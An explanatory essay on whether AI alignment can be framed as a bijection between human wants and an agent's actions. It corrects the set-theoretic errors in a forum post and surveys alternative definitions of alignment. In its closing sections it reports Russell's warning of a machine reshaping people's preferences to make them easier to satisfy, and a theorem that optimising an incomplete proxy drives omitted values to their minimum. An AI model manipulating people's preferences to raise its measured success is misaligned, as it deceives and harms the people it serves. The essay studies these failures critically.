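# Can human values be mapped onto an AI agent's actions? Injection, bijection and cardinality arguments about alignment

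## Sets, mappings and what it means to do what people want

AI alignment is commonly described as the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values (*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, 2026). Some writers have tried to express this idea in set theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with collections and their sizes. They treat alignment as a mapping between the set of everything people want and the set of everything an AI system can do. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *impossibility of anthropocentric alignment*, goes further and claims that alignment "must be construed as a bijection", an exact pairing of wants with actions.

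Can we write "the AI does what we want" as a mapping between wants and actions, and if so, do the sizes of the two collections decide whether the AI can succeed? One argument is that if there are more wants than actions, some wants must go without an action, so the AI will fail however it is trained. Whether this argument holds depends on what goes into each collection and on what mathematicians mean by "mapping" and "size".

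### Wants, values, actions, policies and outcomes

A want is a state of affairs that a person would like, such as a hot drink on the desk or a quiet room. Values are the wider standards by which people rank states of affairs. People often want things that conflict with their values, as when a smoker who values her health wants a cigarette. A want can also be satisfied and end, as when someone who wants a hot drink gets a mug of tea, but values such as honesty and fairness are never completed in this way.

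*Impossibility of anthropocentric alignment* treats wants and values as interchangeable, arguing that valuing a thing implies wanting it because people who never act to protect what they value are liable to lose it. At most, this shows that values give rise to wants. People can still want things they do not value, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but does not value smoking.

Researchers often use the word "values" loosely. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values. Developers usually turn the preferences that people demonstrate into a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour numerically, and then adjust the system so that its output scores highly. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) describes the aim as constraining both an agent's goals and its behaviour using human values, or at least human preferences,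 and adds that values are extremely hard to define quantitatively and consistently.

This is a serious problem for a set-theoretic argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Set Theory* describes sets as "well-determined collections", fixed completely by their elements, so we can't compare the number of human values with anything until we have said what counts as one value. Kindness to animals, for example, could be part of kindness or a separate value. Wants have a milder form of the same problem, since it is unclear whether tea at three o'clock is a different want from tea at one minute past, but we can at least list a few wants and agree to treat them as distinct.

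On the machine's side, an action is one thing the agent can do at a given moment, and the agent's action space is the set of all such actions. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation it may meet. Even a robot that has four actions and can only tell morning, afternoon and night apart has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible policies. An outcome is what happens in the world as a result of an action. The same action can have different outcomes, since opening a window may let in fresh air one day and bonfire smoke the next. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) bases its whole account on this chain from policies to actions to outcomes. It holds that we should evaluate the spread of outcomes that a policy produces under uncertainty.

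"The robot is aligned with its owner" can therefore mean different things. It may mean that for each of her wants the robot has some action that would satisfy it, which is a claim about the action space. It may mean that the robot chooses such an action, for example by making tea when she wants tea, which is a claim about the policy. Or it may mean that the outcomes, taking chance into account, are good by her values. The first does not imply the second, since a robot that can make tea may still open the window every time she asks for a cup. "What she wants" is also ambiguous, because her instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that her behaviour reveals and her actual interests can all differ.

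A claim about the sizes of sets bears most directly on the action space. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* centres its definition of misalignment on mis-specified objectives and differences in information between the human and the system. A claim about size bears much less on these failures, because either can occur with a single want and two actions.

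### A robot with four actions

In the example used below, a household robot can make tea, open the window, close the window or do nothing. Its owner has five wants: a hot drink, warm hands, fresh air, quiet, and to be in two places at once. The table shows which action satisfies which want.

| Action | Hot drink | Warm hands | Fresh air | Quiet | Two places at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make tea | yes | yes | no | no | no |
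| Open the window | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Close the window | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Do nothing | no | no | no | no | no |

The "yes" entries make up the satisfaction relation, which contains four of the twenty possible pairs: (make tea, hot drink), (make tea, warm hands), (open the window, fresh air) and (close the window, quiet). A want is feasible if at least one action satisfies it, so four of the owner's wants are feasible and being in two places at once is not.

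The table is simplified. It gives each action one fixed outcome, although a bonfire could change that outcome, and it considers each want separately. Fresh air and quiet are each feasible, but the owner cannot have both at once because the window cannot be both open and closed.

### Relations, functions and size

Mathematicians call any set of ordered pairs a relation. Suppose there are three guests: Ana, who speaks French and Spanish, Ben, who speaks French, and Cleo, who speaks neither. The pairs (Ana, French), (Ana, Spanish) and (Ben, French) form a relation between guests and languages.

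A function is a relation that gives each element of its starting set exactly one partner in the target set. The language relation is not a function, because Ana has two partners and Cleo has none. The relation between the guests and their ages is a function, because each guest has exactly one age. In *Set Theory*, Button (2021) uses the example of a school class, where pairing students with their final grades gives a function but pairing them with their parents does not.

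A function is an *injection* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. If the three guests hang their coats on hooks 1, 2 and 3 in a row of four, one coat to a hook, the function from guests to hooks is an injection. It is not a *surjection*, a function whose outputs cover every element of the target set, because hook 4 stays empty. If a house has only two bedrooms, and Ana and Ben sleep in the blue one and Cleo in the green one, the function from guests to bedrooms is a surjection but not an injection, because Ana and Ben share a room. A *bijection* is both an injection and a surjection, as when three guests sit on three chairs, one to a chair. Whether a function is a bijection depends on the target set. If hook 4 is removed, the same assignment of guests to hooks is a bijection.

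An injection lets you work backwards from an output to its input. You can tell from the hook whose coat it is, but the blue bedroom could be Ana's or Ben's. Logicians rely on this in Gödel numbering, which gives each formula of arithmetic its own number. *Recasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as Gödelian Incomputability* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) gives the example of "0 = 0". With code 6 for the zero and code 5 for the equals sign, the formula becomes 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000, and you can recover it by breaking that number into its prime factors. The paper contrasts this with an election, which also turns a large object (everyone's preferences) into a small one (the result), but loses much of the information.

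Two sets have the same cardinality, or size, if there is a bijection between them, so the set of three guests has the same cardinality as the set {1, 2, 3}. Button quotes an illustration by the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a waiter who lays one knife to the right of every plate knows, without counting, that he has as many knives as plates. If there is an injection from one set into another, the first set is no larger than the second.

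The definition requires only that some bijection exist, so one is enough to show that two sets have the same size, even if other functions between them are not bijections. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all squeeze onto one chair, the house still has three chairs, one for each of them. The bijection also doesn't have to pair elements in a meaningful way, because cardinality ignores what the elements are and how they relate to one another.

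In the robot example, the satisfaction relation is not a function from actions to wants, because making tea satisfies two wants and doing nothing satisfies none. It is not a function from wants to actions either, because no action satisfies the want to be in two places at once. Restricted to the four feasible wants, it becomes a function, but it is neither an injection (the hot drink and the warm hands both lead to tea) nor a surjection (no want leads to doing nothing). Bijections between the feasible wants and the actions still exist, because there are four of each, but one of them assigns doing nothing to warm hands, which does not satisfy that want.

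### Infinite sets

A finite set cannot be paired off exactly with a proper part of itself, meaning a part that leaves out at least one element. Three guests, for example, cannot sit on two chairs with one guest on each. An infinite set can be paired off in this way. The mapping that sends each natural number n to n + 1 takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on. It sends no two numbers to the same number, and it reaches every natural number except 0. It is therefore a bijection between the natural numbers and a proper part of them, so the two sets have the same cardinality even though one contains an element that the other lacks. In 1888 Richard Dedekind made this property the definition of an infinite set. The best-known illustration comes from a 1924 lecture by David Hilbert, which Button retells. In a full hotel with infinitely many numbered rooms, each guest moves to the room one number higher,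 which frees room 1 for a new arrival.

Suppose each action is paired with a different want and some wants are left over. If both sets are finite, this means there are more wants than actions. It doesn't if both are infinite, because a different pairing may leave no wants over.

Many sets that look larger than the natural numbers can be matched with them one to one. The integers fit into a single list: 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. Pairs of natural numbers also fit into one list if we arrange them in a grid and go through it diagonal by diagonal. A set is *countable* if it is finite or can be matched with the natural numbers in this way.

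Not every infinite set is countable. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory in the 1870s, proved that no function maps a set onto the set of all its subsets. For finite sets this is plain arithmetic, since three elements have eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole. The proof covers every set, finite or infinite, and it is short. Let A be any set and let g be any function that assigns to each element of A a subset of A. Collect the elements that do not belong to their own assigned subset:

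D = {x in A : x is not in g(x)}.

D is a subset of A. Suppose that g(y) = D for some element y of A. If y is in D, then by the rule for D, y is not in g(y), which is D. If y is not in D, then it is not in g(y), so it meets the rule and is in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such y exists and D is not an output of g. Since g could be any function from A to its subsets, none of these functions has every subset as an output. Button sets out the proof for a bijection, but it uses only the assumption that every subset is an output of g.

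For example, each guest could write a list of guests. Ana writes "Ana, Ben", Ben writes "Cleo", and Cleo leaves her sheet blank. Only Ana is on her own list, so D, the list of guests who are not on their own lists, is "Ben, Cleo", which nobody wrote. Whatever the guests write, the same rule produces a list that is missing. The argument is called "diagonal" because, in a table with a row for each person's list and a column for each guest, reversing each entry on the diagonal gives D.

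A set A has at least as many subsets as elements, because each element x can be matched with the subset that contains only x. By Cantor's theorem, it has strictly more. The set of all subsets of the natural numbers is therefore uncountable. The set of infinite strings of 0s and 1s is also uncountable, by the same diagonal argument.

Given enough idealisation, the set of human wants and the set of an agent's policies can both be uncountable. A robot that chooses between two actions at each of an endless series of distinguishable moments has one policy for every endless string of 0s and 1s, and there are uncountably many such strings. If a want is defined as the set of outcomes that would satisfy it, and every set of outcomes counts as a want, there are always more wants than outcomes. The second assumption is a strong one, because with infinitely many outcomes, nobody could put most of those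 sets into words, let alone desire them.

The last tool is the Cantor–Schröder–Bernstein theorem: if there is an injection from A into B and an injection from B into A, then there is a bijection between them. This helps when a bijection is hard to construct directly. In 1877 Cantor wanted to show that a square has exactly as many points as one of its sides. Two numbers between 0 and 1 fix a point of the square, and he alternated their digits to form one number, which fixes a point on the side. Dedekind pointed out a gap in this argument. Some numbers have two decimal expansions (0.5 is also 0.4999…), and once we choose one expansion for each number, the map is an injection that misses some points of the side. With the theorem, which nobody proved satisfactorily until 1897, this injection is enough, because laying the side along an edge of the square gives an injection in the other direction.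 The square therefore has as many points as its side despite having one more dimension, so a difference in dimension between two spaces does not establish a difference in size.

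## The argument that no one-to-one match between wants and actions exists

The bijection claim comes from *impossibility of anthropocentric alignment*, which a writer using the name False Name posted on 24 February 2024. LessWrong (2024) lists the post with two comments and a net vote score of −8.

The author does not claim to be a mathematician. In a note at the top of the post, they explain that they had to teach themselves long division at twenty-five and that serious mistakes may remain. They reasonably ask readers to point these out in comments, because nobody learns what is wrong from a downvote alone. The post does contain serious mistakes, and most of them come from applying to infinite sets rules that hold only for finite ones.

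The author means the conclusion to cover every way of making an AI do what humans want, including two described by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent AI works out what humanity wants and brings it about. Under corrigibility, an AI carries out people's instructions and always lets them stop it. The author treats these as interchangeable because one matches all wants with actions at once and the other matches them piece by piece. The idea goes back to an earlier post, *Contrary to List of Lethality's point 22, alignment's door number 2*, in which False Name (2022) called the two approaches "isomorphs" because they share a flaw. False Name argued that anyone who asks for a thing also wants the best of it, and that an AI that pursues the best may not do what the person asked. But a shared flaw doesn't make two things isomorphic. In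 mathematics, that requires a bijection between them that preserves their structure.

The author had also reached this conclusion before offering the proof. *What “upside” of AI?*, an earlier essay, asserts that alignment with human values alone is impossible, because an AI that acts on our values changes the world, which in turn changes what we value. We value patience, for example, because we often have to wait, so an AI that abolished waiting would make patience pointless. This argument does not depend on the sizes of sets, so it could be right even if the bijection argument is wrong.

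### The premises

The bijection argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Aligning an AI with human wants means establishing a bijection between a "want space" and an "action space".
2. Wants and actions both form vector spaces, except that the action space leaves out combinations that run against the order of cause and effect.
3. The action space is finite.
4. The want space is infinite.
5. So no bijection between wants and actions exists, and alignment with human wants is impossible.

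The author gives three reasons for requiring a bijection. If an AI has no action for some want, it is not fully aligned. If it fails to recognise that a want is impossible, it may use ever more resources trying to satisfy it. Some wants may be achievable but stop people from ever wanting anything else, in which case satisfying them would destroy humanity. The mathematics could be correct even if alignment does not need a bijection.

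The mathematics starts with vectors, which are like arrows with a length and a direction. A vector space is a collection of vectors that you can add together and multiply by numbers under certain rules. For example, you can add two journeys across a flat map, "three kilometres north" and "four kilometres east", or double either of them. The length of a vector is its *norm*, which you find by squaring its components, adding the squares and taking the square root. The combined journey has a norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5 kilometres.

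*impossibility of anthropocentric alignment* defines a want as a vector from the present state of affairs to the desired one. Its components are the elements of that state of affairs, and the number that multiplies it is the strength of the desire. Adding two wants means wanting one and then the other. Actions are defined in the same way, except that the number represents energy or resources. Every want and action must have a finite norm, which indicates that it is possible.

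Time constrains what a person can do more than what they can want. In the author's example, a person at the edge of a field throws a ball into the middle (u), then walks over and picks it up (v). The person can do u + v but not v + u, which would mean picking up the ball in the middle and being back at the edge in the same instant to throw it. The author argues that the person can still want to do v + u, because it is physically impossible but not self-contradictory. The want space therefore contains both u + v and v + u, while the action space contains only u + v.

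If there are finitely many actions and infinitely many wants, it follows immediately that no bijection exists between them. The problem is in the author's reasoning.

### Vector addition ignores order

The author quotes a mathematics dictionary's definition of a vector space, which requires u + v and v + u to be the same vector. Journeys obey this rule, since going three kilometres north and then four east ends at the same place as going four east and then three north. The author says that wants obey it too, because we can combine them in any order in our imagination. But being able to combine wants in either order doesn't show that both orders give the same result, as the rule requires. The author also goes on to count u + v and v + u as two different wants.

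If the order of addition matters, wants do not form a vector space, because vector addition is commutative. If order does not matter, v + u and u + v are the same element, so deleting the expression v + u from the action space removes nothing. The two spaces would then have the same elements, and pairing each element with itself would be a bijection.

The author could represent wants as sequences of steps instead of vectors, just as words are sequences of letters. "Make tea, then open the window" would then differ from "open the window, then make tea", and the example of the ball would still work. But this would remove the norms, which the author's proof about the size of the action space depends on.

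### Scaling makes the actions infinite

A vector space is also closed under scaling, so if it contains v, it contains 2v, 3v and every other multiple of v. The author accepts this for actions, reasoning that an action with more resources behind it is still an action.

This alone makes the action space infinite. Take any action v other than the zero vector (doing nothing). If two of its multiples were equal, say 5v = 2v, then 3v would be zero, and dividing by three would make v zero, which it is not. The same reasoning works for any two different multiples, so v, 2v, 3v and so on are infinitely many distinct actions.

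The proof works as long as repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. This is true in every *ordered field*, a number system such as the fractions or the real numbers in which you can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare sizes. Some number systems are finite, such as the one containing only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, and a vector space over such a system can be finite too. But these systems are unsuitable here because amounts of energy and degrees of desire come in larger and smaller sizes.

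If actions form a vector space, there cannot be finitely many of them. The author calls the action space a "pseudo-space", but by their own account it drops only certain sums, and it keeps all the axioms and every vector. A better defence is that no real machine can put unlimited energy into an action. The household robot can push the window only so hard. The author comes close to saying this later, writing that each situation takes a definite amount of resources to bring about. That is sensible, but it means that you can't scale actions freely, so they do not form a vector space.

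The author also confuses two meanings of "finite". He or she states the theorem as a claim that the action space is "finitely dimensional", but concludes in the proof that the space is finite. The dimension of a space is the number of independent directions in it. A line has one dimension but infinitely many points, so limiting the dimensions of the action space would not limit the number of actions.

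### The proof that the actions are finite

The argument that the action space is finite uses Dedekind's definition, on which a set is infinite if you can pair it one-to-one with a proper part of itself. The plan is to order the actions by norm, remove one, and show that the rest can't be paired one-to-one with the whole. The three cases are removing the greatest action, the least action and one in between.

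To order the actions, the argument relies on the well-ordering theorem, which states that every set has some ordering in which each non-empty subset has a first element. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordering by norm has this property. Two actions can have the same norm, which leaves their order undecided. And if any action can be halved, repeated halving gives smaller and smaller norms with no least among them.

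Even if we grant the ordering, it guarantees a least action but not a greatest one, contrary to what the author says. The natural numbers in their usual order are well-ordered and have no greatest member.

The paper argues that only finitely many actions can lie below the greatest one. If there were infinitely many, they would have more and more components, so their norms would grow without limit. The greatest action would then need an infinite norm, which the paper has already ruled out. This argument would work if the norms were all different whole numbers, because only finitely many whole numbers lie below any given one. But in that case, assuming that a greatest norm exists already amounts to assuming that there are finitely many actions.

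Adding components does not always make the norm grow without limit, either. Suppose one action has the single component 1, the next has components 1 and ½, the next has 1, ½ and ¼, and so on. Their norms are 1, about 1.12, about 1.15 and so on, but never reach 1.16. An action with a norm of 2 is therefore greater than all of these infinitely many actions.

The author removes the least action and tries two ways of pairing the original actions with those that remain. The first pairs each remaining action with itself, which leaves the least action without a partner. The second pairs the least action with the second, the second with the third, and so on. The author rejects this pairing, arguing that because each partner is larger than its action, the partners must eventually become infinitely large.

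But pairing each natural number n with n + 1 works the same way, and n + 1 is always finite. If the argument were sound, it would prove that there are only finitely many natural numbers.

For an action in the middle of the line, the author divides the rest into those below it and those above it. They argue that neither group can be paired off with the whole action space, so the two together can't be either. This does not follow. Neither one guest nor two can fill three chairs, but all three together can. The natural numbers without 5 can still be paired off with all the natural numbers, by pairing each number below 5 with itself, then 5 with 6, 6 with 7 and so on.

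### The proof that the wants are infinite

The author's proof that wants are infinite uses two rows. The top row lists combinations of wants in both orders: u₁ + v₁, v₁ + u₁, u₂ + v₂, v₂ + u₂ and so on. The bottom row lists only combinations in causal order and repeats them to get the extra entries it needs, as in (u₁ + v₁) + (u₁ + v₁). Each top entry is paired with the one below it. Since this matches the top row with a proper part of itself, the author concludes that the want space is infinite.

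The proof assumes that both rows are infinite, which is what it was supposed to show. The conclusion still holds if wants form a vector space, because the multiples of a single want are enough to make that space infinite.

The contents of the bottom row are a much bigger problem. The paper describes this part of the want space as all the single vectors plus all the sums in causal order, which is also how it defines the action space. So if the pairing works, it is a one-to-one match between wants and actions, and the paper sets out to prove that no such match exists.

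The author adds that the action space can't be paired off with a part of itself in this way because it is well-ordered. But a well-ordered set can be any size. By the theorem the author relies on, every set has a well-ordering, including the set of wants, so if being well-ordered made a set finite, there would be no infinite sets.

### One failed pairing

The author's argument that the actions are finite and the wants infinite would be enough to rule out a bijection, but the author also offers a separate proof. It uses a function called I, which on the most natural reading takes each want to the action that has the same steps in causal order. The wants u + v and v + u then both go to the action u + v. Every action is the output for some want, so I is a surjection, but it is not an injection because these two wants share an output. The author concludes that no injection from wants to actions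 exists, and that there are strictly more wants than actions.

But this shows only that I is not a bijection. Proving that the two sets differ in size would require showing that no other function between them is a bijection either.

Consider the function that halves each natural number and rounds down. It sends 0 and 1 to 0, 2 and 3 to 1, and 4 and 5 to 2, so every natural number is the output for exactly two inputs. By the paper's reasoning, there would be strictly more natural numbers than natural numbers. This is false, because pairing each number with itself is a bijection. Similarly, if there are infinitely many actions, having two wants for every action does not mean there are more wants than actions.

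The reasoning would work for finite sets, because eight wants are more than four actions, but the function I would then cause a different problem. A given list of steps has only finitely many orders (two steps have two orders and three steps have six). So if there were finitely many actions, and the function I sent only finitely many wants to each of them, there would be finitely many wants in total. The action space therefore can't be finite if the want space is infinite and a function like I covers every want.

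These proofs also don't depend on the wants being human or the agent being a machine. If they worked, they would show that nobody can be aligned with anyone's wants, including their own.

### A simpler version that works

The author also gives an informal argument, which they describe as the intuition that led to the proof. The physical world contains no actual infinity (a view they take from Hilbert), so there are finitely many actions, but wants have no such limit. This argument is much more promising than the formal proof.

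The author's reason for thinking that wants are unlimited is strange, though. It starts with a want that contradicts itself, such as wanting everything destroyed, including oneself. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false, then Q must be true. The author argues that a want space containing a contradiction therefore contains everything and is infinite.

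People do not want everything that follows logically from their wants. The robot's owner wants the window open for fresh air and closed for quiet. These wants contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, but we can't conclude that she wants something unrelated, such as a crocodile.

Language gives a better reason. Someone can wish for one cup of tea, or two cups, or three, and there is a different wish for every number. So there are infinitely many wishes that people could describe, even though each description is finite. The argument then becomes:

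- A given AI has only finitely many distinct actions.
- People can describe infinitely many different wishes.
- No bijection exists between a finite set and an infinite one.
- So no bijection exists between the AI's actions and the wishes that people can describe.

This argument is valid, and it needs no vectors, norms or orderings. If the AI has n actions, a person could wish for one cup of tea, two cups, and so on up to n + 1 cups. That is one more wish than there are actions, so either two wishes share an action or at least one wish has no action. The argument holds for any finite n, however large.

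The claim that an AI has finitely many actions is plausible as long as its size, energy and time are limited, since physics then bounds the number of states it can be in. The limit on time matters because a robot with four actions and no deadline can carry out sequences of any length, and there are infinitely many of those. You can list these sequences in order of length, and list the describable wishes in order of the length of their descriptions. Pairing the first wish with the first sequence, the second with the second, and so on gives a bijection.

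With the limits in place, the mathematics of the repaired argument is sound. But it shows that alignment is impossible only if the first premise, that alignment requires a bijection, is true, and set theory cannot establish that premise.

### Wants held and wants expressible

Even the repaired argument applies physical limits to the AI but not to people, whose brains are also physical. If a machine of limited size can be in only finitely many states, the same is true of a brain, and finitely many people living for a limited time can have only finitely many wants.

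It helps to distinguish the wants that people hold from the wants that are expressible. A want is held if somebody actually has it at some time. It is expressible if somebody could describe it, whether or not anyone ever wants it. A wish for exactly 48,211 cups of tea is expressible, but it is quite likely that nobody has ever held it. Whether a bijection exists depends on which wants we count and on whether we limit the actions:

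| | Actions within limits of time and energy (finite) | Action sequences of any length (infinite) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants that people hold (finite) | Only if the two numbers happen to be equal | No, because there are more actions |
| Wants that people could express (infinite) | No, because there are more wants | Yes |

If we count only the wants that people hold and only the actions that physics allows, both sets are finite, and set theory doesn't determine which is larger. The set of actions may well be. Suppose that ten billion people each hold a million different wants in their lives, and no two people share any. That makes 10¹⁶ wants. An AI that can only write a single twelve-character message, using 26 letters and a space, has 27¹² possible messages, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Nearly all of them are gibberish that would satisfy nobody, but they still count toward the size of the set.

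A finite brain can arguably hold infinitely many wants by holding a general one. A parent who wants her children to be safe wants them to be safe from every possible danger, including ones she has never thought of. We could count this as one want or as infinitely many. But if we count every case that a general want covers, we should treat the AI the same way. A finite program can contain a general rule, such as "bring as many cups as she asks for", which also covers infinitely many cases. Physical limits would prevent the owner from making nearly all of these requests and the robot from carrying them out.

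*impossibility of anthropocentric alignment* doesn't settle on either meaning. Its want space excludes a mountain of gold, because that much gold might collapse under its own weight, but includes the jump across the field, which is just as impossible. To defend including the jump, the author quotes David Hume, who held that we lose a desire as soon as we discover that it rests on a mistake or that we have no adequate means of satisfying it. The author infers that we can want impossible things as long as we don't think about the means. That may be right, but it also suggests that people would drop many of their impossible wants if they knew more. Later, the author states that we want only what we believe to be possible.

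This makes it hard to keep both the first premise and the fourth. The author writes that for "every human want" there must be some action that brings it about. This sounds reasonable for wants that people hold, but there are only finitely many of those. To get infinitely many, the author has to count every wish that anyone could describe, and then an AI would fail to be aligned because it had no action to match a wish that nobody will ever have.

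## Whether alignment needs a one-to-one match

The repaired argument shows that alignment is impossible if it requires a bijection between wants and actions. The household robot example shows that it doesn't. If we leave out the impossible want, the owner has four wants and the robot has four actions, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 bijections. None of them pairs every want with an action that satisfies it, because the hot drink and the warm hands both depend on tea, and a bijection can assign tea to only one of them. Two of the 24 match three wants correctly, and eight match none. But the robot can satisfy all four wants with only three of its actions.

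A bijection is therefore too strong a requirement. It prevents one action from serving several wants, even though such overlap is usually good. A heater that keeps a room at 20 degrees satisfies infinitely many wants, because it satisfies the want for a room above 18 degrees, above 18.5 degrees, above 18.75 degrees and so on. A bijection also requires every action to match a want, but any robot that can lift a mug can also throw it at the wall, an action its owner is better off not wanting. If the manufacturer gave the robot a second way to make tea, it would have five actions for four wants, so a bijection would be impossible, but nobody would call the robot less aligned.

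A bijection is also too weak a requirement, because whether one exists depends only on the sizes of the two sets. A robot that could only smash the kettle, jam the window, ring a bell or do nothing would also have four actions, and so just as many bijections with its owner's four wants. We could also require each action to satisfy the want it is paired with, but a robot might still have all the right actions and never take them.

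The bijection post, *impossibility of anthropocentric alignment*, comes close to conceding both points. It says every want should have some action to bring it about, which allows wants to share an action and actions to go unused. It also warns that satisfying certain wants would destroy humanity, so even a bijection would not make an AI safe.

### Five weaker requirements

Someone who calls an AI aligned could mean at least five other things:

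1. Coverage: every feasible want has at least one action that satisfies it.
2. Acceptable answers: the agent responds to every instruction with an acceptable action.
3. Joint satisfaction: a single policy satisfies all the wants that are in force.
4. No rejected actions: the agent never takes an action that people reject.
5. Best option: the agent takes the best of the feasible options.

Coverage requires each feasible want to appear in at least one pair of the satisfaction relation, however many wants share an action. Every agent meets this requirement by the definition of a feasible want, even an agent with only one action. An agent can fail to meet it only if people fix the list of wants first, as when a buyer checks a robot against the jobs promised in its brochure.

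The requirement of acceptable answers concerns a function from instructions to actions. This function does not have to be an injection, so the infinitely many wishes in the repaired argument do not by themselves make the requirement impossible to meet. A robot with finitely many actions can answer every request for tea acceptably, for example by making up to ten cups and explaining that it can't make more. Even *impossibility of anthropocentric alignment* describes an AI that leaves a wish unfulfilled for lack of a suitable action as a "benign" failure. The hard part is deciding which answers are acceptable, because if refusing always counted, a robot that refused every request would meet the requirement.

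Joint satisfaction differs from coverage in the order of "every" and "some". Writing S(a, w) for "a satisfies w", the two requirements are:

- Coverage: for every want w there is some action a such that S(a, w).
- Joint satisfaction: there is some policy p such that for every want w, S(p, w).

Under coverage, a different action can satisfy each want, while joint satisfaction requires one policy that satisfies them all. Coverage therefore doesn't guarantee joint satisfaction, just as every lock on a street can have a key without any one key opening them all.

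Suppose the robot's owner wants fresh air in the morning, a hot drink and warm hands in the afternoon, and quiet at night. Exactly one of the robot's 64 policies for the three parts of the day satisfies all of these wants: open the window, make tea, close the window. If at night she wants both fresh air and quiet, no policy satisfies all her wants, even though the robot could provide either one alone. Adding just one action, running a silent ventilator, would solve this, but adding a thousand more ways of moving the window would not.

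Conflicting wants are a much better reason than cardinality to think that an AI can't give people everything they want. If two neighbours both want the last parking space in the street, an AI can't satisfy both, however many actions it can choose from.

The requirement of no rejected actions applies only to the agent's policy, so the robot may be able to throw the mug as long as its policy never selects that action. Doing nothing usually meets the requirement, so it can't be all that people want from an AI. Sometimes no policy meets it, such as when one resident rejects an open window and another rejects a closed one.

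To choose the best option, an agent needs a ranking of the options, not just a list of wants. If there are finitely many options and the ranking is complete and consistent, at least one option ranks highest, even when wants conflict. For example, if an owner wants both quiet and fresh air at night but slightly prefers quiet, the agent closes the window. If there are infinitely many options, there may be no best one, as when one more day of holiday is always better. The best available option can also be bad. And if the agent serves several people, somebody first has to combine their rankings, which is a separate problem.

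### An injection of actions into wants

*Impossibility of anthropocentric alignment* ends by proposing to replace the bijection with "an injection of actions into wants", which it explains as people wanting what is possible and getting AI to do what is possible and beneficial.

Restricting the wants to feasible ones is sound, because nobody can fairly call a robot misaligned for failing to put its owner in two places at once. But alignment doesn't require an injection from actions to wants. If each action had to satisfy a different want, the household robot would fail, because doing nothing satisfies none of them. A robot with three ways to make tea would also fail, because tea satisfies only two wants and two of the actions would have to share one. Yet a robot that could only open the window would pass, even though it could never make tea.

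If an action doesn't have to satisfy the want it is matched with, every AI would meet the requirement, including one that could only break things. The author holds that actions are finite and wants infinite, and there is always an injection from a finite set into an infinite one.

The idea that people should want what is possible also carries a danger. We can harmlessly drop impossible wants from the list we hold an AI to, but changing what people want is not harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) warns in *If We Succeed* that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Such a machine would do well on any measure that counted satisfied wants.

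### How researchers define alignment

The best-known definitions of alignment do not mention a one-to-one match. In the slides for a talk, Russell calls machines beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives". Benefit is then a matter of degree, so a machine can be beneficial without satisfying every want.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell bases his approach on three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain about those preferences, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He models this as an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. The robot has to maximise a payoff that only the person knows, so it starts by assigning probabilities to possible payoffs and revises them as it watches the person act.

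Russell's approach amounts to choosing the best option under uncertainty. He uses "preferences" to mean people's rankings of "lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. For example, the robot's owner might have to choose between guaranteed quiet and opening a window, with a 90% chance of fresh air and a 10% chance of bonfire smoke. A machine that follows these rankings as well as it can may still leave many individual wants unsatisfied.

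The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, counts an AI as aligned if it is only trying to do what its operator wants. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this "intent alignment". The term describes the AI's motives and doesn't imply that it succeeds. In his example, an assistant believes that its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is wrong about what that is.

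Facts about the number of available actions can't refute this definition. A robot that did its best to help with an impossible request would be aligned in Christiano's sense even if its owner got nothing she asked for. An AI that is aligned in this sense could still do a lot of damage by mistake. Christiano accepts this drawback and treats improving an AI's knowledge and ability as separate problems. He also admits that the definition is imprecise, and that "what H wants" (H being the operator) is even harder to pin down than "trying".

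Different readings of that phrase can call for different actions. If a smoker with a bad cough tells her robot to fetch cigarettes, fetching them would follow her instruction and fit her past behaviour. But it would not serve her interests, and it probably would not match the preferences she would have if she were rational and well informed. Some proposals combine several readings, for example by letting people direct an AI as they please unless this would harm somebody else.

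### Wants left out of the target

A defender of the bijection could reply that it at least leaves out nothing people want. An AI that pursues only some of those things may sacrifice the rest to get them. This argument is much better than the one from cardinality, and a theorem supports it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. People's utility, which measures how good the state is for them, rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute has a minimum, and resources are limited, so past a certain point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The designers give the robot a proxy, a utility function that depends on only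 J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step to maximize the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score, so the state would not be final.

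This does little harm if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem covers the cases where it isn't. Optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, roughly one that is bounded and includes its own edges. In practical terms, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises.

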